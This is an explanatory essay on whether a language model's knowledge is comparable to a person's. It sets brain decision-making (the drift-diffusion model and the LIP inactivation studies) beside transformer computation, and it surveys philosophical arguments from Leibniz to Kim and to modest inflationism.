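# Is what a neural network knows comparable to what a person knows? The argument that all cognition is mechanism

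## How a brain reaches a decision and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Because they answer questions about geography or tax law, and mostly get them right, many people say that they know things. Others think "know" is the wrong word. They usually argue that a model only computes and doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France. The usual reply is that a person is only neurons firing and still knows it. The objectors then answer that encoding knowledge isn't the same as being intelligent, since an encyclopaedia encodes a great deal of knowledge but isn't intelligent.

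In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the science historian Matthew Cobb says of today's networks, "They do not understand anything." In the same article Mitchell Ostrow, a graduate student in computational neuroscience, calls an artificial network "basically just linear algebra" with some nonlinear computation added. Ostrow was describing the machinery, and the description is fair. Concluding from it that the network knows nothing is a further step, which this report calls the "just" argument. The *mechanism argument* is the reply that human cognition reduces to neuronal signalling as a model's output reduces to computation, so being mechanical can't by itself disqualify a model from knowing.

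People call two opposing views "deflationary", which is confusing. The mechanism argument sounds deflationary about *people* because it describes human thought as cells signalling to one another. In the research literature, the word usually concerns models. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use "deflationism" for the view that every attribution of a mental state to a language model is misplaced, and "inflationism" for the view that at least some such attributions are accurate or appropriate. By these definitions, someone who makes the mechanism argument is probably not a deflationist. They add that few people hold either view about every capacity, and that most argue about a particular one, such as understanding what words mean.

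The *knowledge* in dispute is mostly propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is so, as opposed to knowing how to ride a bicycle. *Intelligence* is harder to define. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skills, as distinct from how much skill it already has. (The encyclopaedia comeback is strongest when the word is used in this sense.) *Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for being about something. A belief or a map can be about Paris, while a puddle isn't about anything. The term doesn't mean intending to act. *Reduction* means explaining what a system does at one level, such as beliefs and reasons, by what its parts do at a lower one, such as neurons or arithmetic.

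Both the "just" argument and the reply lean on reductions, so it helps to see how far each reduction actually goes.

### One decision in a brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to Quanta Magazine, something like 100 trillion connections. A neuron receives chemical signals through branching fibres called dendrites. These signals are molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a small gap from a neighbouring cell at a junction called a synapse. Some make the neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. If the signals to fire outweigh those against, a sharp burst of electricity called a spike runs down a long fibre called the axon, and the branches at its far end release neurotransmitters onto the next cells.

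A neuron either spikes or doesn't, but its rate of spiking can represent a quantity that varies by degree. Maggots, for example, have a neuron that fires more often the further the body stretches. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs.

Brains learn in large part by changing the connections between neurons. The psychologist Donald Hebb wrote in 1949 that neural pathways strengthen with use and weaken without it. Researchers borrowed this idea for artificial networks. Each connection in an artificial network has a *weight*, a number that sets how much one unit's output affects the next unit, and the network learns by changing these weights.

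Neuroscientists have spent decades studying one very small decision to learn how spikes add up to a decision. Shadlen and Newsome (1996) had a monkey hold its gaze on a point while dots flickered on a screen. A fraction of the dots moved together in one of two directions, and the rest appeared briefly at random places. The monkey reported the direction by moving its eyes to one of two targets. Experimenters can make the task as hard as they like by lowering the fraction of dots that move together.

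*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, describes what neurons in two brain areas do meanwhile. The middle temporal area, MT, processes visual motion. When the dots drift left, an MT neuron tuned to leftward motion typically fires faster than one tuned to rightward motion, but both are so noisy that comparing them at a single moment would often give the wrong answer. The lateral intraparietal area, LIP, is involved in eye movements. Activity there rises for both targets at first, then diverges, and on average it rises fastest in the neurons for the correct target. The moment when their firing rate reaches a fixed level predicts the response. The natural interpretation is that LIP neurons add up MT's noisy signals over time, and the eyes move once the total is high enough.

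The standard mathematical version is the *drift-diffusion model*. A running total x starts at zero and changes by small steps:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence comes in for the correct answer, and s is the size of the random noise dW. The process stops when x reaches +a (correct) or −a (wrong), where a is the bound. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* (Fluegemann, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Balci and colleagues in which the fraction of dots moving together ranged from 0% to 32%. The drift that best fitted people's choices rose roughly in proportion to that fraction.

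The probability of choosing correctly is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

*Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* uses this formula for moving dots, with the noise set to 1. *Using reaction times and binary responses to estimate psychophysical performance* attributes the same curve to Palmer and colleagues.

The formula can be derived from a statistical test for choosing between two hypotheses, which Abraham Wald and George Barnard worked out independently during the Second World War. After each observation, the statistician calculates how many times more likely that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, and stops when the total crosses a threshold. No method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Bogacz and colleagues explain that the drift-diffusion model is the continuous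 version of this test. With bell-curve noise, a step of size dx adds 2v·dx/s² to the log odds. If the two directions were equally likely at the start, the log odds are 2av/s² when the model's total reaches a, so the odds of being right are exp(2av/s²) to 1. The formula expresses those odds as a probability.

With a = v = s = 1, P is about 0.88. Halving the drift, which corresponds to showing weaker motion, lowers P to 0.73, and with no drift P is 0.5, which is chance. Doubling the bound to a = 2, with v still at 1, raises P to 0.98 but slows the decision. The mean time to reach a bound is (a/v)·tanh(av/s²), so the average decision takes about 1.9 seconds instead of 0.8 (taking the second as the unit of time). The trade-off between speed and accuracy therefore follows from the same three parameters.

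### How much of that is the real mechanism?

The simple version of the model predicts that wrong answers take as long on average as right ones if the total starts midway between the bounds and the parameters never vary. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* shows that this version doesn't fit data from rats or humans, and explores whether adding variability between trials can improve the fit.

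The bigger problem is locating the running total in the brain. LIP activity closely resembles x climbing towards a bound, which suggests that LIP does the adding, or at least that the decision depends on it. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two monkeys by switching LIP off.

As expected, LIP firing tracked the monkey's eventual choice much more closely than MT firing did. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation, LIP averaged 0.70 and MT averaged 0.54. The researchers then infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, at the spots where they had found the most typical cells of each area. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP cut it by 3.7%, too little to distinguish from chance. The drug was certainly working in LIP, because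 in another task, where the monkeys could look at whichever of two remembered targets they liked, silencing LIP shifted their choices away from the side of space opposite the infusion.

So the area whose activity best matched the decision seemed barely to matter for it. That is a good reason not to read a mechanism off a correlation. It isn't proof that LIP is idle, though. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in four monkeys on two different tasks, and followed the effect trial by trial. At first all four monkeys were strongly biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced area. Then the bias faded. In most sessions it had nearly gone by 500 trials, even though the drugged neurons were still silent, so other neurons had apparently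 taken over the work. An experimenter who averaged over a whole session could easily miss all this. (Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the dots in the 2016 experiment, which included some very conspicuous movers, gave the monkeys little reason to add up evidence over time.)

The bound may be in yet another area, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing this structure slowed decisions, most of all for the weakest motion, as would happen if the bound a were higher. Silencing LIP did not produce this pattern.

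A much wider survey suggests that a decision involves many parts of the brain rather than one. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. In the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved, the firing of about 4% of all neurons was correlated with the coming choice, after controlling for what the mouse had seen and which side had recently been more likely. Those neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and some of the strongest signals were far from the cortex. Some of this activity may be preparation for the movement rather than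 part of the decision, and recordings alone can't show what each area contributes. But Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out the idea that only a few systems handle a task like this one.

None of this is a reason to think that something other than neurons makes the decision, but "only neurons firing" is still an incomplete explanation. Even for a monkey watching dots, neuroscientists have an equation that describes the choices well but don't yet fully know which cells carry it out.

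### One answer from a language model

With a language model the position is nearly the reverse. Engineers wrote down every step of the arithmetic and can inspect every number in it. (What the numbers stand for, if anything, takes experiments to find out.)

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The network never receives letters. This sentence probably becomes five tokens, one per word. Other words are split into fragments. "Strawberry", an example from Grzankowski and colleagues, may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". Models have had trouble counting the r's in it, and Grzankowski and colleagues think this failure is closer to a limit of perception than a limit of thinking.

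Next, the model replaces each token with a *vector*, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long in a large model. The model also encodes word order. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer does two jobs.

One job is *attention*, which moves information between positions. At every position, the layer multiplies the vector by three matrices of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. At "is", the layer compares the query with the key at each position so far by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It divides each sum by the square root of the list's length to keep the scores in a workable range, then turns the five scores into proportions that sum to 1. It mixes the five value vectors in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector at "is". If "France" has a large proportion,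 that vector now carries a good deal of what the earlier layers computed at "France". A real layer runs many of these mixtures side by side, each with its own matrices.

The *feed-forward layer* does the other job, working on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result (in the simplest version, negative numbers become zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the original vector. Without the nonlinear function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

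At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one last matrix. Out comes a score for every token on the list, usually tens of thousands of scores or more. The *softmax* function makes them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

where z(i) is the score of token i and n is the length of the list. (Attention uses the same function for its proportions.) Software then draws a token at random with those probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest, adds it to the text, and runs the process again for the token after that.

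The model's weights stay the same for every prompt. It uses the same matrices to process a question about France and a question about frogs, and only the vectors differ.

### The same curve

Suppose that only two continuations are possible, "Paris" with a score of 7 and "Lyon" with a score of 5. (These scores are invented, and a decent model's would be much further apart.) Softmax gives "Paris" a probability of exp(7)/(exp(7) + exp(5)) = 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, and "Lyon" about 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 107 and 105 would produce the same result.

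That 0.88 is also the accuracy of the imaginary monkey with a = v = s = 1. The formula is the same, with the gap between two scores in place of the brain model's 2av/s². *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* shows algebraically that the S-shaped rule for choosing between two options is a special case of the drift-diffusion model.

The curve comes from converting log odds into a probability, so it appears wherever there are two outcomes and some quantity that works as their log odds. In chess, for example, the usual Elo formula gives a player rated about 347 points above an opponent an expected score of 0.88, but it doesn't describe how either player thinks. Finding the curve in both brains and language models therefore doesn't show that they decide in the same way, which would have helped the mechanism argument.

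The processes behind the two 0.88s also behave differently in ways that anyone can check. Hard decisions take the monkey longer: as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* puts it, the model predicts longer response times as the choice gets closer to 50–50. A standard language model does the same amount of arithmetic for the next token whether the top two scores are level or ten points apart. (A model that writes out its reasoning first can spend more computation on a hard question, but it does so by producing more tokens. No pair of candidates races towards a bound.)

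Randomness also enters the two processes at different points. In the drift-diffusion model, noise disturbs the running total of evidence at every instant, which is why the monkey makes mistakes. The language model's calculation is the same every time, apart from rounding differences, and only the final draw is random. An operator can switch off the random draw and get "Paris" on every run.

The monkey's 0.88 is how often it is right, while the model's 0.88 is how often the software will pick a certain word. If the two scores were swapped, the same arithmetic would yield "Lyon" 88% of the time, because no step in softmax checks whether the answer is correct.

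### Where the weights come from

Before training, the weights are mostly random numbers, so the output is mostly random too. *Pre-training* adjusts the weights by making the network predict a huge amount of existing text, one token at a time. Suppose a training document continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the network gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.12. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.1. If the network had given "Paris" a probability of 0.88, the penalty would have been about 0.13.

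An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the penalty. (Quanta Magazine credits Paul Werbos with introducing it in the 1980s, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues with an influential paper on it in 1986.) At the final layer, the calculation is simple. The score for "Paris" should go up in proportion to the missing 0.88, and every other token's score should go down in proportion to its own probability. The training program shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. A large model goes through trillions of tokens this way. No programmer types in that Paris is the capital of France. If the finished model reliably produces that answer, it is because training adjusted the weights to make text of that kind more probable.

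Pre-training alone produces a system that continues documents, and a document that begins with a question may well continue with another question. Developers therefore train the model further, typically by showing it examples of good answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Finally, they set tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems or code that must pass tests, and strengthen whatever led to a correct result.

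The claim that a current chatbot is "just predicting the next word" is only partly true. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but after the later training those probabilities no longer estimate how an existing document continues. They have shifted towards answers that people preferred and that passed the checks. The argument that the model is "just" a mechanism doesn't depend on this claim, because the model computes by matrix multiplication whatever its training rewarded.

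### What nobody disputes

People on every side of the argument accept that the two systems differ greatly in physical terms, though they disagree about whether those differences bear on knowledge. Neurons are living cells with DNA and internal structures, as the neurobiologist Mac Shine points out in the Quanta Magazine article. No two look alike, and some signal by electrical current instead of neurotransmitters. A unit in an artificial network is a number that a chip calculates, and it differs from its neighbours in little besides its weights. According to the same article, an artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

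Besides the fast signals at synapses, brains use slower chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread across whole regions and change how circuits respond over seconds to minutes. Standard language models have nothing like this. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy, whose group has proposed adding something similar to artificial networks, thinks equations could stand in for the molecules.

Brains also learn continuously. The monkeys whose bias wore off within a few hundred trials were adapting as they did the task, even though part of their cortex was not working. A deployed language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed until its developers train it again. What a user types affects its answers only by adding tokens to the text the model is processing. That effect ends when the text is gone, unless other software has saved it and feeds it back in later.

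A brain also runs a body. While it daydreams or plans for tomorrow, it regulates temperature, blood pressure and heartbeat and keeps track of hunger, all on about 20 watts. A language model takes in tokens and produces tokens, has no body to regulate, and needs far more power. A fair comparison is difficult, though. Leo Kozachkov, a researcher at IBM, notes that neuroscientists haven't agreed on what to compare, and it isn't obvious whether the brain's energy use should include hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

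## The argument that all cognition is mechanism

People usually offer the mechanism argument as a one-line retort ("and you're just neurons"). It's stronger with the premises written out:

1. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France knows it because of physical processes in her brain. No soul or other non-physical ingredient does any of the work.
2. None of those processes knows anything by itself. No neuron has heard of Paris.
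3. She knows it all the same.
4. A language model's answers also come from physical processes, and none of those knows anything by itself either.

The first three premises describe a system that knows something although none of its parts do. One such system is enough to refute the rule that a mere mechanism can't know anything, and the "just" argument depends on that rule. So anyone who denies that a model knows things needs a reason other than its being a mechanism.

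The argument only requires that some physical process settles a monkey's choice about moving dots, even though researchers don't yet fully know which cells are involved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives two reasons to think one does. Energy and momentum stay constant in a closed system, which seems to leave a non-physical mind no way to move a body. Neuroscientists have also traced the neural processes behind a wide range of behaviour. A dualist, who thinks that the mind isn't physical, can still reject the first premise, but someone who dismisses a model as "just matrix multiplication" on scientific grounds probably won't want to.

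### What follows, and what doesn't

The argument shows at most that a model can't be denied knowledge just because it is mechanical. People often draw a much stronger conclusion that the premises don't support, that a model's knowledge is the same kind of thing as a person's.

Being a mechanism whose parts know nothing is not enough for knowledge of the human kind. An old-fashioned thermostat is such a mechanism. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, and the bending strip closes a switch. If being such a mechanism were enough, the thermostat would know that the room is cold in the way a shivering person does.

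*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, a 2026 study of how models respond to unusual failures, notes that a thermostat's response to temperature is measurable and reproducible, and that calling the device "just" a bimetallic strip doesn't make the response any less real. The study uses this comparison to claim only that models react systematically, not that they have beliefs.

The strong conclusion also requires that the two mechanisms be alike in whatever respect makes the human one a case of knowing. Showing that takes a theory of knowledge and some evidence about models. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) at least proposes a specific likeness. Critics object that a model asked to explain an answer generates more text instead of reporting the computation that produced the answer. The paper replies that people do the same, because whatever part of the brain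 produces explanations has no access to the brain's own mechanism. This is plausible, since nobody can say which of their neurons came up with "Paris". But a thermostat can't report on its own mechanism either, so sharing this limitation doesn't show that two systems are alike in any other way.

### From Leibniz's mill to "Justaism"

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a famous argument against the idea of a thinking machine. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), he asked readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it as if into a windmill. They would find "only parts pushing one another" and nothing to explain a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind* connects this passage with his view that whatever perceives must be a single, indivisible "I". Since matter can always be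 divided further, he concluded that no piece of matter can perceive, however it is arranged.

It's easy to retell the story about a neural network, in which a visitor would find only multiplication. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells and chemicals, and Leibniz wouldn't have minded. He thought that matter in general couldn't perceive, brains included, and he located perception in a simple substance without parts. That is at least consistent. A critic who finds the tour of the network decisive, but also believes that brains think, has to explain why a tour of the brain proves nothing. (A visitor who inspects one gear at a time might also miss what the gears do together, such as grinding flour.)

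In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie pointed out that fever, opium and hunger change what people think and feel, and concluded that a human being is a machine that thinks.

In 1950 Alan Turing moved the discussion from what a thinker is made of to what it can do. He proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Grzankowski and colleagues read him as arguing that nobody should assume without argument that a machine can't think, and that people should judge machines by the standards they apply to one another. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen pal. You could conclude that he had a mind without ever seeing him, so it would be arbitrary to change your view just because he turned out to be a machine.

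In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who used it for systems that string likely words together without regard to meaning. The post is fine as a joke, but as an argument it would be a strong conclusion, that people are such systems too, with no premises to support it.

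In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in 2024 while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the name "Justaism" for the habit of dismissing AI as "justa" mechanism. On this view, GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, so AI overtaking humanity is "justa" fantasy. Aaronson objected that this confuses the empirical question of whether AI will match people at every task with the question of whether it truly thinks. He thought one could answer yes to either and no to the other. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to learn, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation. His distinction also means that a long list of successes wouldn't settle whether a model truly thinks.

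### Next-child producers

Some versions of Justaism appeal to a model's training objective rather than its arithmetic. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) answer "it's just a next-token predictor" with a deliberately silly comparison: evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, so humans are "just next-child producers". Nobody infers from this that humans can't think. It is a mistake to assume that a simple objective must produce a simple system.

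Defenders of this argument concede that natural selection and training on word prediction have different objectives. Our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and competition for resources may have encouraged abilities that word prediction doesn't. However, people wrote most of the training text and had reasons for writing it, so a network that models those reasons should predict the text better. This is a reason to expect that something like human thinking would help with prediction, but it doesn't show that any network has it.

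Hussain and colleagues treat the objection "it's just a machine" separately. Someone who defines cognition as a human capacity can validly conclude that machines lack it, but learns nothing from the conclusion. Researchers on animals made progress by dropping such definitions and asking whether other species have emotions or self-awareness. A milder critic might only demand very strong evidence of machine cognition, because people are quick to see thought in simple programs, as they did with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that ran on short scripts. Hussain and colleagues agree about the danger but add that people also tend to treat human thought as too special to compare with anything.

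They object only to critics who never specify what models lack, and they exempt those who do, such as John Searle and Bender. They do not argue that models think, and they say the question is still open.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the evolutionary comparison more exact in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* separates several levels:

- On the outermost level, evolution shaped the human genome and companies design AI systems. Neither can put in everything by hand. A genome has no room for your native vocabulary or your mother's face, so evolution supplied algorithms for learning instead, and AI companies did the same.
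- On the next level, those algorithms learn by predicting. According to a theory called *predictive coding*, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections towards whatever would have predicted it better. A language model does much the same with tokens during training.
- Learning then builds a picture of the world and procedures for dealing with it. Someone who meets a tiger will predict what comes next better if she knows that tigers pounce.
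- At the bottom is the strange machinery that carries out the procedures.

Alexander claims that AI is a next-token predictor only at the levels where a person is also a predictor of sense data. A child doing a sum is carrying the one, not thinking about reproduction or what her teacher will say next, even if both pressures shaped her brain. Alexander admits that comparing next-token prediction with evolution, as Hussain and colleagues do, mixes up two levels, and that evolution corresponds better to a company pursuing profit.

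He illustrates the bottom level with research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where to break a line of text. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The research found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on a curve that twists through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. It therefore predicts the break through a geometric calculation rather than by looking up which word usually follows which.

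If predictive coding is wrong about brains, the comparison between sense data and tokens would fail, but evolution would still be an example of an objective that doesn't describe the thoughts of the creatures it produced. Alexander's claim that in both humans and AIs the middle-level procedures "look like good, normal thinking" is less well supported. The line-break research shows that Claude has a procedure for line breaks, but not that whatever Claude does with tigers resembles what a person does.

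Shanahan can sound like a Justaist, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he protests that readers have mistaken an earlier paper of his for a reductionist attack on language models. He uses "model" strictly, for a function from tokens to probabilities that does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot. He thinks it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the bare model, but misleading to speak of "the beliefs of a completely passive entity". He objects to the model's passivity rather than to its being a mechanism, and this objection is weaker once developers build something more active around the network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a model in a loop of software that lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. In such a system, predicting tokens can amount to following a policy for action,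 even though the predictor itself is unchanged.

### Four ways to explain a mind away

Grzankowski and colleagues give the most careful analysis of "just" arguments. They look at attempts to debunk a model's apparent mental states by pointing to where its behaviour came from. Some appeal to how developers trained the model, and others to how it computes its output. Some conclude that the behaviour can be explained without the mental state, and others that the model can't have that state. The examples below are theirs, simplified.

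| | The mental state is unnecessary | The mental state is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | A model describes its experiences. Its training text contained many such descriptions, so there's no need to suppose that it has any experiences. | A system can learn to write coherently by predicting words, or by living among speakers and working out what they intend. Only life among speakers produces understanding. |
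| Appeal to mechanism | A model appears to assert things. Successful next-token prediction accounts for this without beliefs. | A model playing a game treats "pain" as a penalty. But it only multiplies matrices, and pain requires a body. |

An argument that models can't have a mental state needs a premise about what that state requires and evidence that models don't meet the requirement. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that critics have either. A network might learn to represent what people intend because doing so helps it predict what they write, and it's hard to prove that this hasn't happened. Cognitive scientists also still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore call the prospects for such arguments "bleak", which seems too harsh. A disputed premise may still be true, and simply pointing out that neurons are mechanisms too doesn't answer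 the argument that a model is the wrong *kind* of mechanism.

An argument that the mental state is unnecessary must meet two conditions. The first, *Competition*, is that accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the mental one. The second, *Better Explanation*, is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

### Two true explanations of one act

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The *computational* level describes what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level describes how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The *implementational* level describes the physical material that carries out the steps. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) applies these levels to both brains and models.

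The monkey's problem is to judge which way the dots are moving. The steps apparently consist of adding up evidence until it reaches a bound, and the material is neurons. If the monkey looks left, "the evidence for left reached the bound first" and "these neurons fired" can both be true explanations. A scientist who found the neurons responsible would have learned how the monkey adds up evidence, and wouldn't conclude that it hadn't been doing so.

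For a language model, "it predicts the next token" describes the problem that pre-training sets, while "it multiplies matrices" is much closer to describing the implementation. Neither describes the algorithm that gets from the question to "Paris", though people offer both as complete explanations. If a model has anything that deserves to be called knowledge, researchers should look for it in that algorithm. The line-break research explained one small piece of how models work at this level, but *Understanding Large Language Models* judges that current methods are still far from explaining everything that models do.

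Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the debunker must either accept that neuroscience debunks human beliefs in the same way or say why mechanism and belief compete as explanations of a model's behavior but not of a person's. They similarly argue that "next-token prediction", as a description of training, is general enough to cover many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, is both prediction and a small exercise in logic.

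People who make this argument accept that some explanations compete. For example, training on human reports of experience plausibly fully explains why a model produces such reports, and this explanation competes with the suggestion that the model is conscious.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Marr's scheme makes it look easy for neural and mental explanations to coexist. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that it isn't, at least where causes are concerned. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as four principles that are each plausible but seem impossible to hold together:

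- Some events have mental causes. (She says "Paris" because she knows the answer.)
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (Her tongue moves because certain neurons fire.)
- Mental causes are distinct from physical causes.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless two independent processes happen to converge on it, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a match in it.

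Her knowledge and her neurons aren't independent in that way, because the state of her neurons determines what she knows. So if her neurons are enough to move her tongue, her knowledge seems to play no further part in causing the movement. Kim's defenders add that it would be a massive coincidence if billions of people's actions all had two sufficient causes, and that we shouldn't posit more causes than we need.

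If this is right, the explanations do compete. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, but observe that many philosophers would rather accept two causes than give up the idea that wanting something makes people reach for it. They quote Jerry Fodor, who wrote that "it's the end of the world" if wanting something doesn't cause the reaching.

One reply is that it is no coincidence for an effect to have two causes when one guarantees the other, as when a boxer's fist and his knuckles both move a punchbag. Critics answer that something that always accompanies a cause might still do nothing itself, just as a knife's shadow follows the knife but doesn't cut.

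Christian List and Peter Menzies change the account of causation instead. On their view, a cause is something that makes a difference to whether the effect happens. If the woman hadn't known the answer, she wouldn't have said "Paris". If a few of her neurons had fired differently, she would probably still have known it and still have said it. So her knowledge, rather than the exact pattern of firing, made the difference. This account preserves mental causes, but it may go too far, because it seems to imply that the physical event wasn't a cause.

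On James Woodward's account, something is a cause if intervening on it changes the effect. Convincing someone that carrots are poisonous will make her stop eating them, so her belief is a cause. But a proper test should hold everything else fixed, and nobody can change a belief while holding the brain fixed. Woodward replies that the test doesn't require holding the brain fixed, since that is impossible.

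Kim's own solution was to identify mental causes with physical ones. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains that he thought mental states can cause things only if they are identical to physical states. On this view, a person's knowledge can cause her to speak because it is a state of her brain.

Philosophers haven't agreed on a reply, but the dispute about models doesn't depend on one. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) observes that the problem arises in any system with levels of abstraction. If neurons leave no causal role for a person's knowledge, then arithmetic leaves none for a model's. By the same reasoning, transistors leave none for the arithmetic, and the molecules in a brain leave none for the neurons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the problem may extend to biology, geology and economics.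 So exclusion might be a reason to doubt mental causes in general, but not in models alone.

Kim's solution also bears on the strong conclusion. He accepted that hunger in a person and hunger in a shark are different physiological states, and he concluded that "hunger" is a functional concept that applies to both rather than a single property that they share. Knowledge in a person and knowledge in a model would presumably be different physical states too. Someone who agrees with Kim could therefore grant that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France and still deny that its knowledge is the same kind of thing as a person's.

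### Is the mechanical explanation better?

Even if the mechanical and mental explanations compete, the mechanical one must still be shown to be better. It is appealing because it is simpler, accounting for the answer without positing beliefs as well as matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides only between explanations that are otherwise equally good. "It multiplies matrices" isn't a good explanation because it fits any output, and would have explained "Lyon" as well as it explains "Paris". In the same way, matter in motion accounts for everything people do, but nobody can use that fact to predict what they'll do next.

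A mental explanation, by contrast, makes predictions that an experimenter can test. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who realises that Sally now has a false belief will say that she'll look in the basket. If a model passes because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also pass very different tests of that ability. A critic might respond that the mechanical explanation also makes a prediction, that the model will fail when someone alters the story slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from another hypothesis, that the model is matching superficial patterns. A model that multiplies matrices could be matching such patterns or keeping track of beliefs.

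This argument refutes the slogans. A mechanical explanation can still debunk a mental one, but only if it is specific about the mechanism. Suppose researchers looked inside a model, found a store of memorised Sally–Anne stories, and showed that the model failed the test whenever they disabled the store. Their explanation would make its own predictions, and it would be a serious rival to the idea that the model understands false beliefs.

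Grzankowski and colleagues end with a view they call *modest inflationism*. On this view, people's habit of attributing mental states to models counts as evidence that models have them, though further evidence can overturn it. They think such attributions can be legitimate for states that don't demand much, such as knowledge, belief and desire, but advise more caution about consciousness. Another version of their abstract adds a practical form of the view, which allows people to talk about models as if they had minds when that is useful, provided they weigh risks such as emotional dependency.

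Their example of an undemanding account of belief comes from Fodor. On this account, to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to have an inner state with that content that plays the usual causal role of a belief. If a model has such a state, they say, it has an "F-belief". They count the F-belief as genuinely mental even if it has none of the self-awareness or emotion that can accompany a human belief, and even if Fodor's account is wrong about humans.

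This goes slightly beyond the weak conclusion but falls well short of the strong one. Its starting point is the least secure part, because people also attributed understanding to ELIZA, which Grzankowski and colleagues mention as a case where further evidence overturns the attribution. Whether a model has any F-beliefs depends on what is inside it and on what it takes for an inner state to have content.

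### Doubting belief on both sides

*Eliminative materialists* question even our assumption so far that a person knows Paris is the capital of France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) defines their view as the claim that common sense is deeply wrong about the mind, and that some or all of the mental states it recognises don't exist.

Reducing something is different from eliminating it. Physicists reduced heat to the motion of molecules, and heat is still real. Chemists eliminated phlogiston, the substance burning things supposedly gave off, because it never existed. Reduction and elimination are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, an influential 1965 article by Richard Rorty appeared to claim both that sensations don't exist and that they are nothing but brain processes.

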